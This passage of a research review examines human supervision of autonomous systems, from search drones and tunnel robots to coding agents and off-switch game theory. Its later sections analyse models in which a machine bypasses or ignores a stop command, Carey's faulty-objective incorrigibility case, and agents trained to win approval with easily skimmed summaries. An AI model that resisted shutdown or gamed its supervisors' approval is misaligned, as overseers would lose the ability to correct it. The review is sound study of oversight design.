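Designers can also specify when the machine should hand a decision to a person. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) propose this for drones that look for people in rivers and other emergency scenes. A drone would act alone when its vision software was reliable and involve the operator when it was not. For example, if it detected a possible victim with low confidence, it would ask the operator to confirm the detection before abandoning its search to track that person.

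The software's confidence isn't enough to decide when to hand control to the operator, because vision software can be wrong even when its confidence is high, especially in conditions missing from its training, such as snow. The proposed system therefore also compares the current scene with the training images. It ignores small fluctuations in the estimate, which could otherwise cause repeated handovers. If several drones need help at once, the operator gets the most important requests first, and the other drones act on their best estimates until the operator is free.

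Abraham and colleagues had not yet built the full system, so they could not report whether it reduced needless interventions. The system would give operators fewer reasons to interrupt a drone that did not need help, provided they trusted it to request help when necessary. If a drone failed without detecting the problem, however, an operator who had learned to wait for requests would still have to notice and step in.

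### Four robots underground

A University of Colorado team relied on such limits in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in September 2021. One supervisor oversaw two wheeled and two legged robots for 60 minutes as they searched for 40 objects in tunnels, caves and a mock subway station (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*).

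The robots could continue without a connection. Their planning software avoided steep drops and used cautious settings for the robots' width and height, which kept them out of some narrow passages. When two robots met, one waited for the other to pass. By default, a robot returned to where it could transmit once it had found three unreported objects or had held one unsent report for five minutes. A supervisor who lost contact with a robot therefore had less reason to worry about it.

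Apart from driving each robot onto the course at its launch, the supervisor took manual control five times, for about 18 minutes in total.

| Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave passage | 4 min | Robot reached a new area |
| Cross a foggy tunnel | 10 min | Robot reached a new area |
| Keep a robot away from the exit | 24 s | Robot stayed on the course |
| Walk a robot down stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the connection was intermittent |
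| Keep another robot away from the exit | 21 s | Robot stayed on the course |

The drives through the cave and the fog led to eight of the 18 objects the team found. *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* attributes two to the cave and six to the fog in its text, but one of its tables reverses these numbers. According to Biggie and Heckman, the robot had stayed out of the narrow cave because it was more likely to get stuck or fall there. The supervisor judged that risk worth taking. That intervention was valuable partly because the robot's own limits were so cautious.

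The two interventions near the exit, which took 45 seconds in total, may have been needless. The team made them out of caution, but the software treated the area outside the course as already explored, so it should not have sent the robots there. The attempt on the stairs took longer and gained nothing, but the supervisor had a reason to try because the robots could not plan a route down stairs by themselves.

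The supervisor's information was limited but not consistently poor. The video was only about one compressed, low-resolution image a second, but the connection was better than the team had expected over most of the area the robots explored. The supervisor used the images to find five objects that the robots' software had failed to report.

One mission can't show whether the limits reduced the number of interventions, because the team did not run the same course with less constrained robots and the supervisor had practised extensively. The supervisor also had little time to interfere while watching four robots and checking reports, and missed three objects because of the workload. Even with the limits, one robot slipped on a rock and fell, and another stopped working because of a hardware fault.

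### Do supervisors step in less when failures are contained?

No published experiment seems to have varied containment alone and measured how often supervisors intervene. In a related simulator experiment, *Safety Compensation for Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, An and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of extra safety support from the car during a handover. The support had no significant effect on how quickly drivers took over, but it did affect how they controlled their speed. Because the drivers were supposed to take over, the experiment couldn't show whether the support would have made them willing to leave the car alone.

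In other simulator experiments, the car could stop itself safely, but around two-thirds or more of drivers still took over at least once. Most of them steered around the obstacle, and some hit cars in the next lane. These drivers may have understood that the car would stop safely but preferred to keep moving. On a test track, drivers generally did not intervene when a car braked or steered to avoid a box. None of these experiments compared the same car with and without its fallback.

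A better test would give supervisors the same machines, displays and failures with and without containment, and tell only some of them about the containment. If people respond to how much harm a failure would do, those who are told should step in less. If they step in mainly because they dislike not knowing what the machine is doing, as the Coventry participants may have done, telling them should make little difference.

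### Limits that supervisors misunderstand

A supervisor who doesn't know about a limit will keep stepping in as before and lose most of its benefit. Believing in a limit that isn't working is worse. In the table at the start of this section, a supervisor who wrongly believes that failures are contained steps in only 7% of the time and allows 133*c* of harm, compared with 89*c* for one who knows they aren't.

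Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a system it depends on has failed. A pilot who does not know these exceptions might wait for a recovery that will not come. The design requires a warning when the aircraft is too slow, and pilots learn how the system works before they fly with it.

Designers sometimes disable a safeguard because it acts too often. Abraham and colleagues describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected her six seconds before the impact but did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before it. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in those circumstances to reduce erratic behaviour, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. Braking at 1.3 seconds would have been too late to avoid her. An alert at six seconds might have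 given the operator time to act, but the software had then classified her only as an unknown object. Alerting the operator to every unknown object could have produced so many false alarms that operators stopped heeding them.

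## Do people who supervise AI software agents intervene too much or too little?

People who supervise AI software agents often approve dangerous actions. They may also interrupt agents needlessly, but nobody has measured how often, because that would require knowing what the agents would have done without the interruption.

### Supervising by reading

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, AI models that read files, edit code and run commands. Each of these steps is a tool call. The supervisor is usually the developer who assigned the task and follows the work as text on a screen.

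Developers often combine the two roles that Baum and Laux distinguish. They approve or refuse commands when an agent requests permission, and they watch the rest of its work and can interrupt it.

Software mistakes are often easy to undo because developers keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. *L*, the loss from waiting, should therefore be small for most steps. The exceptions can be serious, since a command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

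The supervisor's information is poor mainly because there is too much to read, which is unusual. Little of it is missing or late. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The agents made about nine tool calls for every developer message, and in 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent passed at least one task to another agent. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. More than half found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

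### A model of when to hand over control

A supervisor who can't read everything has to decide how closely to check and when to take over. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this as a choice between two ways of running a project. Under human direction, a person decides what to do next and how much effort to spend checking the AI's suggestions. Under autonomous operation, a fixed AI policy chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. Human direction is more reliable but takes more effort.

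The model assumes that errors cluster, because an agent that has misread something may build on the mistake. In one recorded session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already inspected code containing it.

In the simulations, the rate of errors is

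λ = μ + (1 − e)H

Here μ is the baseline rate, *H* is the extra risk left by earlier errors, which fades, and *e* is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose the baseline is 0.6 errors an hour and two recent errors have each added 1. Without checking, the rate is 2.6. An effort of 0.8 removes 80% of the added risk and cuts the rate to 1.0. If the added risk halves every 30 minutes, the rate falls to 1.1 after an hour without new errors, even if nobody checks, and the supervisor can consider handing control back.

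The supervisor chooses how urgently to hand over, expressed as a rate ν, but not the exact moment. The average wait is 1/ν, so a rate of two an hour means an average wait of half an hour. This suits decisions about how to divide up a long project, and Yan and colleagues leave emergency stops out of the model. The best policy maximizes progress and final quality, minus the costs of operation, checking and handovers and a penalty for unstable results.

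The researchers used trial-and-error learning on simulated projects to find a good policy. It scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. The table shows how the learned policy changed with the assumptions, for projects that started with the AI in charge.

| Change to the assumptions | Time under human direction | Errors per project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 5.4 |
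| Earlier errors add half as much risk | 1% | 5.6 |
| Earlier errors add 1.5 times as much risk | 74% | 5.1 |
| Fixed cost of human direction is 25% lower | 76% | 5.1 |
| Fixed cost of human direction is 25% higher | 14% | 6.2 |

A developer who seldom takes over and lets more errors through may therefore be acting sensibly if their time is expensive. If handovers are expensive, it can instead make sense for the developer to keep control for longer. When the simulated project began under human direction, doubling the fee for each handover raised the share of time the human was in control from 58% to 82%. An observer who saw that developer keep control after the trouble had passed might wrongly attribute it to distrust.

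These results depend on the assumptions that checking weakens the chain of errors and that the supervisor notices each error as it happens. The researchers tested neither assumption, and the second is doubtful when the record is too long to read.

### Do earlier errors predict later ones?

Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster. Using 163 recorded sessions from five software projects, they fitted two models to 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. One model included a fading effect of earlier errors, and the other used the same background information without that effect. The first model predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On average, it made the observed timing about 1.2 times as likely per error.

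The improvement is modest and based on little data. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed an earlier one in the same session, and they came from eight sessions. In a previous test with 20 errors, the 95% interval for the improvement in timing ran from −2.1 to 6.5, so there may have been no improvement. The researchers set up the larger test after exploring the data, and the error labels were provisional. In a separate analysis of 950 benchmark runs, earlier failures also helped to predict later ones, though the analysis counted only technical failures such as malformed commands.

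Clustering does not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task can produce several unrelated errors. Supervisors can still treat an error as a reason to look more closely, because others are more likely to follow it. Whether looking closely prevents further errors depends on what causes them.

An error is also a weak reason to interrupt an agent immediately, because agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share was 55% in one set of tasks and 33% in another, so it varies a good deal with the agent and the work.

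Suppose a few more steps would show whether the agent is going to recover, and there is a 48% chance that it won't. By the earlier formula, interrupting at once is better only if the delay would do at least slightly more harm than a needless interruption. That is true when the next step could delete customer records, but seldom when the agent is editing a draft. The study shows how often waiting could help, but it tested no human supervisors, so it can't show how often people intervene too soon.

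Interruptions can also disrupt work that was going well. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), corrections from an AI critic worsened the results of agents that usually succeeded and modestly helped those that usually failed. In *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents working with a human as an equal partner completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human still more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In a flight-rebooking task, an agent working alone booked the wrong cabin. An equal partnership and a human-led process both booked the right one, but the human-led process took 50% more turns.

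### What approval and interruption rates can't show

In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a developer's message and the point where the agent stops.

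Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start to those who gave up. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned to hold back, or the agent may have needed less help.

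In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. These rates are weak evidence of whether people intervene too much. Interrupting 9% of turns is excessive if the agent goes seriously wrong in 2% of them, but may be too little if it goes seriously wrong in 30%.

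Approval rates have the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, so they reject 30 of every 1,000. That rate is consistent with too much intervention or too little. If only one of the 1,000 requests is dangerous, at least 29 of the rejected requests are not dangerous, and many of those rejections may be needless. If 100 are dangerous, users approve at least 70 of them.

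### Dangerous commands that people approve

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a command they know is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

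The company wanted people to adopt the product it was testing, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Developers working on a live system might be more careful. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall to 5%. Even so, a rate of 13.6% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

The company did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. If we assume 3%, the rate at which users reject requests in normal work, their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 0.8, which is weak. Their cut-off would be right if one request in 1,000 were dangerous and blocking a dangerous request were worth about 310 needless refusals. If a needless refusal wastes a minute, that is about five hours of work, and losing a company's database does far more harm. But if only one request in 100,000 were dangerous,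 blocking it would have to be worth more than 500 hours of work, and approving nearly everything would be easier to defend. So for most dangerous commands, we can't judge whether people intervene too much or too little without knowing how common those commands are, and nobody has published that rate.

People seem to watch for wasted work more than for danger. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its permission requests. Developers who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

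Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and approving a routine action quickly can be sensible. But 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to excuse.

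### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. A developer has to do their own work while judging a fast stream of mostly harmless actions, so approval becomes routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The agent also does the work that used to keep the developer's skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983, observing that operators of better machines get less practice for the rare occasions when the machines fail.

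Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If companies train agents to win approval, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then find errors even harder to spot.

The experiment with planted commands supports the claim about routine approval, but there is less evidence for the claim about lost skill. A decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep, while a lost skill is harder to recover. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, or from self-reports. In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of the code they were responsible for. Their worry is a reason to study the question, but none of the studies discussed here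 has followed developers for months and measured whether they catch fewer of an agent's errors.

Lost skill could lead to too much intervention as well as too little. It lowers *d′*, so a supervisor who can no longer tell good work from bad may interrupt sound work or approve faulty work. It also lowers *B*, because a developer who no longer understands the code will correct it less well.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it goes. Their remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, planted errors to test supervisors' attention, and reviews of whole batches of work. More permission requests could make matters worse, because each one reinforces the habit of clicking "approve".

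### The evidence for needless interruption

There is some evidence that people interrupt needlessly, but it is weaker. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings for success and found that one of the most common failures was that the user ended the session by interrupting the agent before it had delivered anything useful. Some of those users may have seen that the agent was on the wrong track. The 50 sessions also cannot show how common such interruptions are, because they were selected as the worst of almost 18,000.

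Anthropic used its own AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the slow agents would probably have finished without intervention. Impatience with slow progress also led people to take over from the robot arm in *Q-OIL*. But the 17% can't be used to count needless interruptions, because it combines slow agents with stuck ones, which would not have finished.

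Most of what developers object to is real but not disastrous. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, extracted 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine failures to follow the developer's instructions or intentions. That is not the share of all objections that were justified, because the researchers had already discarded cases where the record did not support the complaint. About 90% of the episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. The study counted only failures that a developer complained about, so it leaves out cases where a developer should have intervened but didn't.

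Agents cause some needless human involvement by asking unnecessary questions. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked a question on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests, even though they already had the answer. A supervisor who has to answer such questions from a dozen agents has less attention left to notice a dangerous command.

*ReplayRCA* uses replay to score AI supervisors. Similar replays could supply the missing measurement for people, but no published study appears to have tried this. Researchers would need to let the interrupted agent continue without the intervention several times, because its behavior varies. Judges who don't know which results are which could then compare them with what the developer achieved. Researchers could also look for missed interventions by having developers step in at moments when they had originally let the agent carry on.

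## Should the power to override or stop a system ever be limited?

Some limits on overriding a system are reasonable, but a system should probably not be able to refuse a stop command because it calculates that the supervisor is mistaken. Even if most stop commands are needless, that calculation may contain the error that prompted the command. The case for limits is stronger when a supervisor redirects or takes control of a system than when the supervisor stops it. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to have override and stop functions, but it does not directly address needless use of them.

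### A machine that can bypass its off switch

A machine built to achieve a goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when that reason disappears. In the game, a machine with one planned action can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the machine off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0. The machine's objective is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

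Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. A human who judges perfectly will stop the action only if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 9 on average. The machine does better by waiting, even though the action was 90% likely to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is better whenever the human judges perfectly and the action could turn out good or bad.

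Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor stops a share *f* of good actions and lets through a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth

9(1 − f) − 2m

With *m* at 10%, this falls below 7 once *f* exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, the supervisor stops 27 of every 100 actions, 18 good and 9 bad. Two-thirds of the stops are needless, but waiting is still no worse than acting at once.

The reason is that a stop is still evidence that the action is bad. When *f* is 20%, an action that the supervisor stops has a one in three chance of being bad, so carrying on would be worth (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 20) = 0, the same as being off. When *f* is 30%, the chance is only one in four, and carrying on would be worth +2.5. A machine that maximizes expected value would then bypass the switch. Needless stops therefore weaken a machine's reason to obey the needed ones. *Human Control* (2023) proves that machines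 of this kind will shut down when they should, but the proof assumes that people never request a shutdown they don't need.

The more confident a machine is that its actions are good, the fewer mistakes its supervisor can make before waiting for approval is worse than acting at once. If only 1% of actions are bad, acting at once is worth 9.7. Waiting for a supervisor who lets through 10% of the bad actions is better only if the supervisor stops fewer than 1.8% of the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

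When the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², their formula for the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. If the human's decisions have nothing to do with the action's value, π′ is zero and waiting for the human can only make the expected outcome worse. The first term grows with uncertainty, so designers could make a machine more willing to wait by making it less certain, but a machine that is less certain than the evidence justifies will serve people badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a machine has less reason to accept an irrational person's stop if it is too certain, and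 asks so often that it is inefficient if it is too uncertain.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

An off switch gives a person only two choices, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders of any kind. In its model, a person repeatedly tells a robot what to do, and the robot uses those orders to estimate what the person values. The robot can then follow the latest order or do something else. If someone has ordered coffee on 19 mornings and then presses the neighbouring button for soup, the robot may do better to bring coffee.

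Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with an accurate model of the person always does at least as well as one that obeys every order. Obeying every order is optimal only if the person never errs. The worse the person's judgement, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a warehouse robot's model includes speed and energy use but not noise. If a supervisor sends the robot the long way round to avoid a busy office, the order will seem to be a mistake according to that model. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but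 still outperformed blindly obedient ones.

Being wrong about how often the person errs also changed the behaviour of the theoretically optimal robot, but not that of a simpler one that used whichever preferences best fitted the orders so far. The simpler robot can also help detect missing features. It should nearly always agree with an order when that order is its only evidence, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders while it ran this check, and keep obeying if the check suggested that features were missing. This improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err towards obedience for now.

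The simulated people made random errors, most often when little was at stake. A supervisor with intervention bias errs consistently in one direction, which is harder to detect. If someone always interrupts a robot that pauses because they can't tell a pause from a breakdown, the robot may wrongly infer that they value speed.

### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Supervisors with poor information do not, and the machine may know things they can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not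 running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is the newer one, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best one, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though the user reasons without error.

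Giving the human more information can mean that the machine should ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask a user who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant should ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. If either side has all the information the other has, it can make the decision alone without any loss. In remote supervision, each side usually has some information the other lacks. For example, a car may have a better view of the road than the person monitoring it, but that person may have just heard by phone that the next street is closed.

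These results assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff, that there is only one decision and that the user is rational. Garber and colleagues also caution that the payoffs may not capture everything people value. For example, a user might accept a lower average payoff to keep the final say.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can detect the faulty bracket, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of one. The average is (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = 49, so an operator who goes by that average will let the robot proceed even if it asks. Asking would incur a penalty of 100 without changing the decision, so the robot proceeds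 without asking even when it detects a faulty bracket, and the load falls.

Suppose instead that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, and the operator knows this. The operator will then stop it whenever it asks, and the average rises to (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 100) = 271. If the robot asked before every retrieval, its requests would carry no information. The operator would keep approving them, as users of coding agents tend to do, and the average would fall to 49 − 100 = −51.

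The operator's error here is failing to intervene, which a limit on overrides would not prevent. Informative requests from the system do help. Tong finds that operators can learn what requests mean over repeated rounds, both from the requests and from what happens afterwards. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly aims for a machine to learn to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is safe, so that people don't have to intervene unnecessarily.

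### Why a stop command may need protection

In all these models, the machine shares the human's objective, or at least tries to learn it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. If the attempt fails, the machine may lack the reasons to obey that it has in these models.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. There is a 10% chance that the machine's objective has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so that it counts a serious harm as a benefit. Separately, there is a 50% chance that the human's preferences make one of the actions worth −50. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the machine takes the harmful action and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that the action is highly beneficial. This produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases.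 The human can gain at most 2 in any case, so the machine does more harm than good on average, whatever the human orders.

If the programmers hard-code the machine to stop when told, the human can order a safe action worth 1 and shut the machine down if it does something else. The average value is then 0.9. The stop command works because it does not depend on the part of the machine that contains the error.

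Hard-coding fails if the machine can avoid the situation where people can stop it. When Carey adds a route around that situation, the faulty machine takes it and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that only makes up for what the machine would lose by stopping is fragile, because it works if the detour leaves the machine slightly worse off but not if it leaves the machine slightly better off.

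The earlier example shows how likely an error must be to justify protecting the stop command. Suppose a supervisor stops 30% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, so that three-quarters of the stops are needless. If the machine's figures are right, obeying is worth 6.1 and acting at once is worth 7, so protecting the command loses 0.9. But if the machine has underestimated the harm and a bad action is really worth −200, acting at once is worth 9 − 20 = −11 and obeying is worth 6.3 − 2 = 4.3, so protecting the command gains 15.3. By the threshold formula, protecting the command is worthwhile if the chance of such an error is above 0.9/(0.9 + 15.3), or about 6%. The opposite error matters less, because a machine that overestimates the harm will tend to obey anyway.

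Some researchers would give shutdown strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh a stop command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that no single score for a machine to maximize can guarantee safe shutdown and several related properties across a broad class of situations. It therefore proposes separate scores and ranks those for safety above the one for the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for strict priority. Under such a scheme, a machine obeys even if the supervisor stops many good actions, so any reduction in needless stops has to come from elsewhere, such as training or better displays.

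Even if a stop command has strict priority, designers must still decide what the machine should do when it receives one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the shutdown requirement relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary between them. A car on a level crossing, for example, should clear the tracks before it stops. Designers can write such an exception in advance and others can inspect it, which is much safer than letting the car estimate whether its supervisor is competent.

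Designers can solve the problem of the toddler's off switch in a similar way, by deciding beforehand who can use it. The car then doesn't have to judge whether each press is wise. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) considers when machines might rightly refuse orders, but adds that machines are sometimes wrong and that operators should not accept every refusal. A machine that may refuse some orders therefore needs at least one order it can't refuse.

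### Stopping, redirecting and taking over

Stopping a robot requires less of the supervisor than other interventions do, because the supervisor only has to judge that halting is better than carrying on. Redirecting the robot also requires a better plan, and taking over requires constantly updated information as well.

| Command | What the supervisor needs to know | Limits that may be reasonable |
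|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whether halting is better than carrying on | Restricting who can give the command; specifying how the machine halts |
| Redirect | A better plan than the machine's | Checking the plan against the machine's sensors; requiring a second opinion on dangerous instructions |
| Take over | The machine's condition from moment to moment | Requiring training and a good connection; returning control automatically |

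Milli and colleagues say a driverless car should yield to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who accidentally switches on manual driving. If the car can stop safely, a child who presses a stop button would probably do much less harm than one who gets control of the steering.

Whether stopping is safe matters a great deal. In the off-switch game, being off is always worth 0. Suppose instead that stopping is worth −15, because the car would halt somewhere dangerous. Stopping a good action then turns +10 into −15, while stopping a bad one only improves −20 to −15. If the supervisor catches 90% of bad actions, waiting for their decision is worthwhile only if they stop fewer than 2% of good ones, compared with 20% when being off is worth 0. Restricting the stop button is one possible response, but making the stop safer would remove most of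 the problem and keep the button available for emergencies.

Designers can also limit how long an intervention lasts. Herrmann defines interventions as temporary, so the automation resumes after a set time or event, and the user can clearly see that it has. This could have helped in the simulated pasteurisation plants, where some people stayed in manual control after it had stopped being useful. Automatic resumption would be a poor rule for an emergency stop, because a robot with a broken camera should not start moving again just because a set time has passed. Herrmann treats an emergency stop separately, as something that ends the process altogether.

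### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

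These requirements are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. EU lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

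Article 14 doesn't mention needless intervention, but some of its wording is relevant. A supervisor who understands what a system can do should be better at recognising problems the system can solve alone. Oversight under the article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an override works against that purpose if it creates such a risk, but not if it only wastes time.

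The article also seems to allow some limits. It requires that people be able to override a system, but not that every instruction take effect unchecked. A car that requests a second opinion before following a dangerous route could probably meet this requirement, but a system that people cannot stop would have difficulty doing so. Courts may read the wording differently.

One provision limits what people may do when they accept a system's output. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no equivalent check on people who reject the output.

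*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, which does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The same criticism would apply to a rule about needless intervention if it also focused on providers. A provider can explain how a system recovers from faults, but the company using it decides how many screens each person watches and whom to blame for a delay.

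Compliance tests could also encourage needless overrides. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets automation bias in the Act as excessive trust in AI outputs. If a test for this bias contained only faulty outputs, a supervisor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A fair test would also include correct outputs and count how many the supervisor overrode.

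### Standards for remote vehicle operation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. According to a July notice (United Nations, 2026), the UN Regulation will bind the countries party to the underlying agreement, except those that give notice that they object or do not intend to apply it.

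The draft referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination. An April proposal for a second version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), calls for clear distinctions between remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, companies could hardly report needless interventions consistently, because one might count answering a car's query as an intervention and another might not.

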